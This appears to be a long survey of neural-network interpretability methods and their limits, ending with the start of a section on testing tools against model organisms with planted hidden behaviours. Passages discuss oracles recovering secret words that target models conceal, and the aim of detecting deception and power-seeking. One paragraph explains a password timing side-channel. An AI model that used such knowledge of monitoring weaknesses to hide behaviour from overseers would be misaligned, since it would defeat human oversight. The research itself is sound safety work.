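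The researchers already knew what a good explanation of the chip would contain. The chip has registers that each hold a byte, and an arithmetic unit with circuits for adding. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. They were testing whether any of the methods would lead a researcher to this description.

They first damaged one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. They call this removing a transistor, but they actually forced its input high, which left it permanently on.

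| Effect of the damage | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| Stopped all three games | 1,560 |
| Stopped two games | 200 |
| Stopped one game | 186 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly wrong.) The transistors in the last row form parts of general-purpose circuits such as adders, though a researcher might conclude from that row that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. Presumably one game's opening code needed an operation that the others didn't, and a fourth game might need it too. Jonas and Kording suggest that damaging the chip would have been more informative if it had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, but someone would need the instruction set to write such a program.

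They also plotted tuning curves, as neuroscientists do for neurons, showing how often each transistor switched on at different brightnesses of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The five transistors whose curves the paper shows had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness, and their tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

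Correlations between transistors looked much like those between neurons. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggested that they acted independently. But a model that assumed independence was bad at predicting how many would switch on together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in recordings from neurons and have hoped it would show how neurons interact, but the chip produced it with simple, fully known connections.

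Averaging the activity in different regions of the chip produced rhythms that resembled brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording then used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. The test correctly detected the registers' effect on the accumulator. However, it also falsely indicated communication between two independent parts of the instruction decoder in Donkey Kong, and in Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers.

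In their most ambitious analysis, Jonas and Kording approximated the activity of all the transistors as mixtures of six patterns, a form of dimensionality reduction, and compared these patterns with 25 known signals inside the chip. Some patterns closely followed the two phases of the clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings were correct, but identifying a clock signal doesn't explain what the chip computes. Jonas and Kording could recognise the signals only because they already knew what each one did.

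None of these methods worked with the chip's own units. A register stores a number as eight bits, and how much a bit switches has no simple relation to the number. Going from 64 to 65 changes one bit, while going from 64 to 63 changes seven. What happens to the number next depends on the current instruction, but most of the analyses counted or averaged activity over periods that the researchers chose without reference to instructions. The six patterns were linear mixtures, but transistors combine signals nonlinearly and form a hierarchy of gates, adders and larger modules.

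Jonas and Kording had complete recordings and could change any transistor, yet they didn't manage to explain how the chip computes. Their result doesn't rule out that an outsider could. They applied common methods in straightforward ways to three games running without a player, and they say that knowing to look for adders would have helped a great deal. Brains also differ from processors in many ways, so a method that fails on one could work better on the other. Still, the result is strong evidence against the idea that more data alone would be enough.

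### Weights as a program

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, a leading researcher in white-box interpretability, compares studying a network to reverse engineering a program, which means working out what the program does without its source code. He matches parts of the network to their counterparts in conventional computing.

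| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program binary (the machine code) | Weights |
| Processor | Architecture |
| Memory during a run | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature |

Here, a feature is a direction in activation space that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. In these terms, Jonas and Kording recorded the processor's activity but did not identify the program or its variables.

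Olah uses the comparison to explain how anyone could understand a system with too many possible inputs to test. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible pairs of inputs, but its code may be a single line. Someone who understands that line knows what the program will do with every pair. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does with every input, so someone who understood them could know its behavior in the same way.

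Olah argues that even the realistic inputs to a network, which are a small fraction of the possible ones, are far too many to examine, since almost any object could enter a photograph from any side. He accepts that the largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights, but points out that people have eventually understood very large programs, such as operating systems. He expects a network to be at least as hard to understand. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because people wrote those programs and organised them so that others could work on them.

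Someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` stand for learns little from a line such as `y = x + 5`. A weight describes how one activation affects another, and Olah argues that we can likewise understand it only if we understand both activations. A reverse engineer has to divide memory into variables and then work out what each one means from how the program uses it. Olah therefore sees finding the equivalent variables in a network as the central task of interpretability.

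He also explains why some variables might be easy to find. A processor's instructions act on whole bytes, so programmers have a reason to store each item in its own byte instead of scattering its bits across memory. Similarly, many networks apply an activation function, such as ReLU, to each neuron separately. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1. If each feature has its own neuron, the activations are (1, 0), and ReLU leaves them unchanged. If the features instead lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, the activations might be (0.71, −0.71). ReLU replaces the negative value with zero, leaving (0.71, 0), which represents both features at half strength. Lining the features up with neurons avoids this mixing, which is some reason to expect training to do so.

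Olah uses the term "privileged basis" for a set of directions that a network's operations favour in this way. The residual stream of a transformer largely lacks one, so rotating it, along with the matrices that use it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Even where a privileged basis exists, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have developed other ways to look for variables, including sparse autoencoders.

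### How reverse engineers work

*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* contains interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's notes from a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona. Yona says that converting machine code into assembly language, a readable list of instructions, is easy, but understanding what those instructions do together is hard. Programs are often many megabytes long, so an expert tries to find the relevant part and ignore the rest.

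Yona's main technique starts with black-box tests, even though he has the code. He runs the program on many inputs, guesses how it might work, and looks for inputs that would distinguish between his guesses. He also thinks about how a programmer would probably have written the program. Beginners tend to follow every detail of how data moves between registers, while experts look closely only once they have found something important.

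Unusual patterns in the code provide further clues. For example, decompressing an image involves many multiplications of fractional numbers, which most other parts of a program don't need. If the code that loads images calls a block full of these multiplications, that block probably does the decompression, though neither the call nor the multiplications would be convincing evidence alone.

Reverse engineers also pause programs while they run, sometimes using an output to work out where to look inside. Suppose someone wants to find the code that checks a serial number, and knows that a wrong number produces an error message. She can set the program to pause whenever it calls the function that opens a message window, then enter a wrong number. When the program pauses, she can follow its record of which functions called which back to the check.

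Outsiders can sometimes exploit a small internal signal without seeing any code. Some programs check a password one character at a time and stop at the first mistake, so a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to reject. Anyone who can measure the delay can find the letters one by one. An eight-letter lower-case password then takes at most 208 guesses if the timing is precise, compared with up to 209 billion for someone who learns only whether each guess was right.

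Nanda uses the conversation to propose a similar plan for studying networks. Researchers would train a small model on one task, learn in detail how it works, and then search large models for the same patterns. He regards a match as suggestive evidence, not proof. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding circuits is hard in the worst case, which is one reason to want such shortcuts.

### Known operations and unknown variables

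The comparison between networks and programs holds for their operations. Anyone who knows a network's architecture knows how it multiplies, adds and transforms its activations, just as a reader of the 6502 manual knows what the opcode A9 does. But disassembling gpt-oss-20b in the same way would produce a list of billions of multiplications and additions, with no indication of what the numbers represent.

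Nanda's notes describe this as a big difference from software. Programs usually store images, text and other inputs in standard formats that reverse engineers can recognise, but finding how a network represents something takes a lot of work. Standard formats exist partly because different programs and programmers have to exchange data. A network's internal variables only have to be usable by later parts of the same network, so they don't have to follow a convention that an outsider would recognise.

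Yona also describes a program, extracted from an internet router, for which even the processor is unknown. A reverse engineer can still reason that the program must contain loops, move data in memory and refer to registers, and can look for bytes that fit these expectations. Researchers who have a network's architecture don't face that problem, but they run into difficulty later, at the stage when a reverse engineer would normally start to recognise the data.

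Recent experiments in which language models read weights illustrate the difference. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network as text, without any tools. The model correctly identified the game the network had learned to play, Breakout, with 99 per cent confidence. However, Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the prompt labelled the network's inputs, each of which stood for a particular kind of object in a particular square of the screen. Three lines of Python were enough to turn the first layer's weights into maps of where each kind of object mattered, and a person could easily spot the paddle along the bottom of the map for Breakout.

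Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, tested GPT-6 Astra on networks they had trained to play three other games. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles appear in nine holes and the player hits them with a particular action. Astra located all nine holes and named the game in each of three runs. It was clearly using the weights, because when an earlier network had learned to use only six holes, Astra found those six. But it wrongly inferred that the player caught moles by stepping on them and that the network avoided the action that hits them. In another game, it failed to identify that a spaceship was firing the bullets the player had to dodge. Astra could read the labelled layout of the board but mostly missed how the games worked.

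Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with most of the labels removed, including the names of the datasets and of the classes that the outputs stood for. One classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of pictures of vehicles and animals, but Ahmed had changed the order of its outputs. Claude correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together. These were the vehicles, but in the usual order they would be bird, deer, dog and horse. Claude described the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

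Another classifier identified types of land in satellite photographs with 99.57 per cent accuracy. Opus found a feature that responded to green and favoured one of the outputs, and concluded that the output meant "frog", when it actually meant trees. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and anyone would find it hard to trace 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply. A reader who followed the computation back to the pixels might well have found the right meaning. These errors show that someone can read numerical relationships correctly and then supply the wrong variables from memory.

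### Transformers compiled from known programs

Researchers can check an interpretation properly only if they know the right answer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for ordinary transformers. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by writing the program first. Their compiler turns programs in a language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP operations that act on each position separately become MLPs, and those that average values from selected positions become attention heads.

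One program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x", including the current letter. For the input "xacx", its variables take these values:

| Letter | Is it "x"? | Fraction so far |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1/2 |

In the compiled transformer, the residual stream has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the inputs, such as the letter and its position, and the other two hold the variables in the table. An MLP calculates whether the letter is "x", and an attention head then averages the results. The compiler gives every variable its own part of the stream, so a researcher knows exactly what a correct interpretation should include.

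This layout is much tidier than anything training is likely to produce. Lindner and colleagues therefore trained a single matrix to compress the 14 numbers into fewer, and left the model's other weights unchanged. With six, the model did the task about equally well. With eight, the variables the program needed mostly kept their own dimensions, the identities of the other letters disappeared, and the position variables shared overlapping directions. A standard method that keeps the directions with the most variation did not preserve the needed variables in the same way. As with V1 and V2 in the brain, the activity that varied most was not necessarily what the next stage used.

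A program for sorting numbers gave a more surprising result. The program finds each number's place in the sorted list by counting how many numbers are smaller, then moves it there. The compiled model stores the place as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the right position. After compression, the model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match. It seemed to have replaced the row with a single number whose size gave the place. Even someone who knew the source program would have misread this variable if they relied on the compiler's labels.

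*InterpBench* (2024) offers more realistic test cases whose circuits are still known. It uses Tracr's models as templates for training 85 new transformers with more ordinary weights. The training relies on interchange interventions, the kind of swap that Geiger and colleagues made in their adding network. Replacing a variable in the intended circuit must change the output as the program predicts, and replacing anything outside the circuit must not change it. The finished models passed both tests every time on held-out inputs. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 such circuits, with 163 labelled components, to test whether AI agents can work out what each component does.

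A neural network can also learn to recover source code from compiled weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained one on pairs of RASP programs and the weights that Tracr produced from them. It recovered the exact program in more than 30 per cent of test cases and an equivalent one in more than 70 per cent. Since every example came from the same compiler, the network could learn that compiler's conventions, so these results are little evidence of how well the method would work on weights from ordinary training.

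Goworek and colleagues studied a network that GPT-6 Astra had written directly, without training, to play Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and its units worked like on/off switches. The researchers asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to each translate the weights into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Two units tracked the ball's direction, four predicted where it would land, and the next layer moved the paddle there. Both models also found that the network ignored the bricks.

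In this case, reading the weights gave a complete explanation. The comparison with the trained Whac-A-Mole network is unfair, because the models could analyse the Breakout weights with Python but Astra had no tools for Whac-A-Mole. Still, a network trained to play Breakout in the usual way had almost no zero weights, so its structure would probably have been much harder to translate. Lindner and colleagues similarly recommend treating compiled models as a minimum test. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large language model, but a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a large language model.

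Training that forces most weights to be zero can also produce more readable networks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes such models, trained on Python code. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP writes two values into the residual stream, one marking the presence of a quotation mark and the other distinguishing single marks from double. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The head's use of these values supports the researchers' labels for them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that even single weights often have recognisable functions in such models, but generally not in ordinary dense ones.

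## Methods that try to recover a model's own encoding

Unlike a compiled transformer, an ordinary language model doesn't come with a list of its variables and their locations, so researchers need another way to find a code that its later layers follow. They try four kinds of method, which take their codes from the model's output layer, statistical patterns in its activations, a researcher's hypothesis, or the training of a second language model.

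### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens takes the table that turns the final residual stream into logits and applies it to the stream at an earlier layer. If $W_U$ is the table and $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$\text{logits}_\ell=W_U h_\ell.$$

The logit lens ranks every token in a model's vocabulary after each layer. With gpt-oss-20b and the prompt "The capital of France is", a researcher can look for the layer at which "Paris" becomes the top-ranked token. The method requires no labels or training. Barez and colleagues report that early layers tend to spread the probability over many tokens and later layers narrow it down, sometimes only in the last few layers.

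The table is part of the model, but only the output layer uses it, and later layers may use a middle layer's state quite differently. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens and a residual stream of two numbers. The score for "Paris" is the first number, and the score for "Tokyo" is minus the first number. After a middle layer, the state is (0, 2) for France and (0, −2) for Japan. A later layer adds the second number to the first, which gives (2, 2) for France and a 98 per cent probability of "Paris". At the middle layer, however, the logit lens gives both tokens a score of zero for both countries, so it misses the difference between France and Japan that is already in the state.

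The tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell=W_U(W_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, on average over many texts. For gpt-oss-20b, each layer's translation would contain about 8.3 million numbers. In the two-token model, the tuned lens would learn to add the second number to the first and give "Paris" its final score of 2.

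Because the tuned lens learns to match the final output, it can use information that the model does not. For example, another model could have the same middle states, but later layers that get the answer from the position of "France" and never use the second number. The second number would still match the answer, so the tuned lens would learn the same translation for both models.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 method, the Jacobian lens, that takes its translation from the later layers themselves. It uses gradients to measure how a tiny change in the state at layer $\ell$ would change the final state, and averages the result over many prompts and over the current and later token positions:

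$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right],\qquad \text{logits}_\ell=W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

The table shows the score that each lens would give "Paris" at the middle layer, leaving out the rescaling step (norm).

| Method | Later layers use the second number | Later layers ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned lens | 2 | 2 |
| Jacobian lens | 2 | 0 |

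Only the Jacobian lens distinguishes the two models. It has other weaknesses. Because it averages effects across prompts, they may cancel out when a state makes a token more likely in some prompts and less likely in others. It also describes states one token at a time, so a high score for "photo" might refer to photoperiodism or to something else that begins the same way. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was informative from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers. Readings from earlier layers were noisy, and those from later layers mostly repeated the output.

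Researchers can test any of these readings by changing the state and watching the output. The Jacobian lens makes this easy because it gives a direction for each token at each layer. If adding the direction for "Tokyo" makes the model behave as if it were thinking of Tokyo, the later layers read that direction roughly as the lens does.

### Sparse autoencoders

The lenses can describe a state only in tokens, but a model may have variables that no single token expresses. Individual neurons are poor candidates for these variables because many respond to several unrelated things. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The features interfere with each other only slightly as long as few are active at once.

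A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features. It converts an activation $h$ into a long list $a$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

$$a=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}a+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In the basic design, training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_j a_j.$$

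The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which favours reconstructions that use few of them. The directions have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

Suppose an autoencoder with $\lambda=0.1$ and no constant terms has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) in several ways.

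| Features used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 0) at 1.2 and (0, 1) at 1.6 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| (0.6, 0.8) at 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) at 1.95 | (1.17, 1.56) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The penalty favours one feature over two, as intended. It also favours slightly understating the feature's strength.

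Dictionaries built from real models can be very large. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writes that Anthropic, the company he heads, found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for music genres that express discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Researchers name features by examining the texts that activate them, often using another language model to do this.

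The autoencoder learns its code only from patterns in the activations, since neither term of the training objective depends on what later layers do. Suppose a layer represents France, Paris, Japan and Tokyo by adding two directions of length 1 for each word, one for European or Asian and one for country or city, with all four directions at right angles. A dictionary with one feature for each property would use two features at strength 1 for every word, for a total of 2. A dictionary with one feature for each word would use a single feature at strength 1.41. Both have four features and rebuild every activation perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty. Training would therefore favour the second dictionary even if later layers used the continent and the type of place separately, as the first dictionary represents them.

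Evidence that a feature belongs to the model's own code must come from elsewhere, usually from interventions. Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Later layers therefore respond to that feature much as its label suggests. But this test would not identify the better dictionary in the example. Strengthening the "France" feature would make the model behave as if the subject were France, even though its later layers use "European" and "country" separately. To detect the mismatch, a researcher would have to change the continent without changing the type of place.

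A dictionary can also leave out information. Researchers can measure this by replacing a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. Even if predictions on ordinary text get only slightly worse, the dictionary may lack a rare feature that an investigator cares about.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

A researcher can also start with a hypothesis about the network's algorithm instead of collecting features first. In this general method, the researcher writes down the algorithm, chooses a location in the network for each of its variables, and tests the match with interchange interventions, the swaps that Geiger and colleagues used on their adding network.

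For example, an algorithm $C$ adds three digits by first computing $S_1=x+y$ and then adding $z$. Let $a$ be the input (1, 2, 3) and $a'$ the input (4, 5, 6). If we run $C$ on $a$ but give $S_1$ its value from $a'$, the result is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If location $L_1$ in a network $N$ holds this sum, then copying the contents of $L_1$ from a run on $a'$ into a run on $a$ should also produce 12. In general, the hypothesis requires

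$$C^{S_1\leftarrow a'}(a)=N^{L_1\leftarrow a'}(a)$$

for every pair of inputs, of which three digits allow a million. If the same is true of the location for $z$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Every change to one of its variables then corresponds to a change inside the network that has the same result.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A logic program can solve such problems by comparing matching phrases and combining the results. A BERT-based network got 88 per cent of the test problems right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46 per cent.

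One hypothesis was that BERT stores the relation between the objects of the two sentences, such as whether they are the same or unrelated. If so, copying the internal state that stores this relation from another pair of sentences should change BERT's verdict in the same way that changing the relation changes the program's. Geiger and colleagues found that BERT partly followed the program, while the LSTM showed no such structure. This is good evidence about BERT, but the contrast with the LSTM is less informative because the LSTM got more than half of the problems wrong and so could hardly match a program that gets them all right.

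In this method, the researcher supplies the variables and tests them by intervening on the network and observing its behaviour. A test may fail because the algorithm is wrong or because the researcher looked in the wrong place, so Geiger and colleagues search many locations.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer also match the model's. Interchange interventions come closer to testing explanatory faithfulness than comparing final outputs does, because they test one intermediate variable at a time. But a researcher can't compare a variable such as $x+y$ with an activation vector until she has chosen a code that relates them.

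### Activation oracles

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by giving copies of a model further training. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At an early layer, a program adds an activation $v_i$ from the target model to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder:

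$$h_i'=h_i+\|h_i\|\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

If the oracle's activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the target's is (0, 20), the result is (3, 9). A target activation of (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of the target's activation but not its length.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The oracle's encoding therefore comes from these examples and from what it had already learned about language and the world. All the correct answers are facts about text, and the training doesn't test whether the target model uses the information in the oracle's answers.

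Oracles can nevertheless report some facts that are absent from the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues trained target models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only the sentence "My name is" followed by a person's name. Oracles for three openly available models answered questions about the person's favourite food, country and so on correctly about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent.

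Earlier verbalisers did worse on a stricter test. Li and colleagues invented both the people and their attributes, such as foods and countries, and taught them only to the target model. Neither of the two verbalisation methods they tested gave any correct answers. Karvonen and colleagues used real attributes, such as pizza, which an oracle can name more easily or guess.

### Whether oracles report or invent

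An oracle can give correct answers by working out what text the target model was processing and then answering from that text. Researchers call this text inversion. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. An ordinary language model given only the reconstruction answered 64 per cent of their questions correctly, the same as the better verbaliser.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes of publicly released oracles to text inversion. It also reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that they confidently made up details when asked for specifics. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) cites text inversion as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. It proposes improvements that include better conversational training data and activations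 from several layers at once.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model to reconstruct the text from a single activation and another to answer questions using only the reconstruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, their best version scored 0.62 on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle. In further tests, it invented patients' names in clinical summaries far less often than verbalisers trained to answer questions directly.

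The gain on the main test may be somewhat inflated, because the same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. In 37 per cent of the best version's outputs, at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats. A reconstruction is easy to check against the original text, but an investigator who has that text doesn't need the reconstruction. She would want an oracle mainly for information that the text does not contain.

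In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested oracles on target models that give hints about a secret word but never write it. Four oracles named the right word in 17 to 65 per cent of cases. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of layer. For one model, it was 41 per cent with activations from three-quarters of the way through the layers but 6 per cent with activations from halfway.

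Torrielli and colleagues also tested whether the oracles' confidence indicated when their answers were right. The numerical confidence that an oracle stated was useless. In one example, it was 100 per cent for both the correct answer, "blue", and a wrong one. Asking the same question 20 times worked better, with 75 per cent of the samples agreeing on the correct answer and 10 per cent on the wrong one. Scoring each of the 20 possible words directly worked best, but an investigator would need a list that included the secret.

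Checking whether samples agree doesn't catch a mistake that an oracle makes every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) describes a systematic failure of this kind. Training an oracle on activations from a model with a secret word could make it worse at finding that word, although Bersia and Gaintseva had expected it to help. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 per cent for those trained on a model with the same secret.

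Probes could still recover the word from inside the oracles that failed to name it, so an oracle can also contain decodable information that it doesn't use. Traces of the word were probably present throughout training but never helped answer the training questions, so the oracles learned to ignore them. The differences were smaller for target models that refused to discuss their secret.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. The training signal is the similarity between the rebuilt activation and the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved.

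Scoring a description by how well the activations can be reconstructed from it avoids the need for labelled answers, but a good reconstruction doesn't prove that every claim in the description is true. Zhao and colleagues point out that the description might convey only the gist, or that the two models might develop a private code. For instance, they could come to use "harbour" for activations unrelated to harbours without lowering the score.

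Li and colleagues suggest a more direct check, which is to find inputs that the verbaliser and the target would answer differently. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it must be getting information from them beyond the text. Researchers would still need an intervention to find out whether the target uses that information.

### Several codes for one network

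Each of these methods can produce more than one answer for the same network. Suppose a model represents eight compass bearings as points spaced evenly around a circle. A sparse autoencoder with features for north, east, south and west would do exactly as well as one with features for north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. The random starting values used in training would determine which set of features the researcher gets. Barez and colleagues list such instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and features that never become active. They recommend training several autoencoders from different starting values and checking which features recur.

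Finding the same features in repeated runs is useful evidence, but it can't rule out a bias that every run shares. In the example of France, Paris, Japan and Tokyo, every run might learn one feature per word because the sparsity penalty always favours that solution.

Interchange interventions can also confirm incompatible accounts of how a network works. Suppose a network keeps $i$, $j$ and $k$ in three separate units and adds them in a single step. One researcher believes it adds $i$ and $j$ first and keeps their sum in the first two units. Another believes it adds $j$ and $k$ first and keeps their sum in the last two. Each runs the network on 2, 3 and 4, but replaces the values in the two units they think hold the sum with values from a run on 5, 7 and 9.

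| Units replaced | Prediction | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| The first two | (5 + 7) + 4 = 16 | 16 |
| The last two | 2 + (7 + 9) = 18 | 18 |

Both researchers will be right for every pair of inputs, although the network never adds two of the numbers before the third. Causal abstraction deliberately ignores such details, so both descriptions are arguably correct at a coarse level. They are adequate for predicting the effects of these interventions, but not for saying in what order the network works. Hadad, Katz and Bassan built a toy network that presents a similar choice, since two different circuits in it each reproduce every output.

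Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved the more troubling result that unrestricted codes can match almost any network to any algorithm. If every input produces a different state at some layer, a researcher can write a table that labels each state with the value the algorithm's variable should have for that input. Some interventions call for a combination of values that no input produces. For each of these, she can add to the table any unused state from which the network goes on to give the algorithm's answer. Every experiment will then succeed, because she used the algorithm to write the table.

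A success is stronger evidence if the researcher chose a simple code in advance and tested it on inputs she had not used to find it, because the test could easily have failed. Barez and colleagues suggest that small test sets are one reason very flexible probes can appear to find a property even in random noise.

### The dispute over reverse engineering

Researchers disagree about whether these problems are temporary. Amodei made an optimistic case in 2025. His long-term goal is an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing problems such as deception and power-seeking. He argues that developers can't rule out dangerous behaviour in systems they don't understand, and that asking a deceptive model about its intentions is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

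As evidence of progress, he cited circuits that researchers had traced through large models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". He said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He worried mainly that powerful AI might arrive before interpretability was ready.

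Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. Any such explanation would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

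They also point to these methods' poor record. One type of saliency map, which is supposed to show which parts of an image matter to a classifier, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the classifier's layers. A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. Google DeepMind spent months studying how its model Chinchilla did one task, but the components it identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

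In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. This is strong evidence against using them as detectors, at least for that task. It is weaker evidence against using them to explain a model, because a detector can succeed by using information that the model ignores.

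The argument about compression is less convincing than the track record. People could consult an explanation of a network one part at a time, as with the operating systems in Olah's comparison. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change behaviour. This may well be more practical, but it also requires white-box access and a choice of encoding. A direction labelled "honesty" needs the same tests as a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

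By 2026, research had shifted partly towards practical uses but had not abandoned the larger aim. Zhang and colleagues review over 200 papers, focusing on how to locate a behaviour inside a model and then change it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. Barez and colleagues distinguish a "pragmatic" approach, which judges methods by their performance on safety tasks, from an "ambitious" one, which seeks complete understanding. They say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures, and they treat interpretability as one safety method among many.

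The evidence from 2026 supports this cautious view more than either side's forecast. Oracles that miss a secret word in at least a third of cases, and can't identify which cases those are, fall far short of Amodei's goal for 2027. But the failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott list mostly involve particular tools and explanations that turned out to be incomplete, so they don't show that a trained network has no code that people could learn to follow.

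## Head-to-head tests on models with planted behaviours

Methods for uncovering hidden behaviour are hard to score on an ordinary language model because nobody knows which hidden behaviours it has. Researchers therefore train a known behaviour into a model, give investigators different tools, and count how often they find it. Such models are often called "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study. If investigators succeed more often when they can see a model's internals, the difference is an estimate of what that access adds, at least for those models and investigators.

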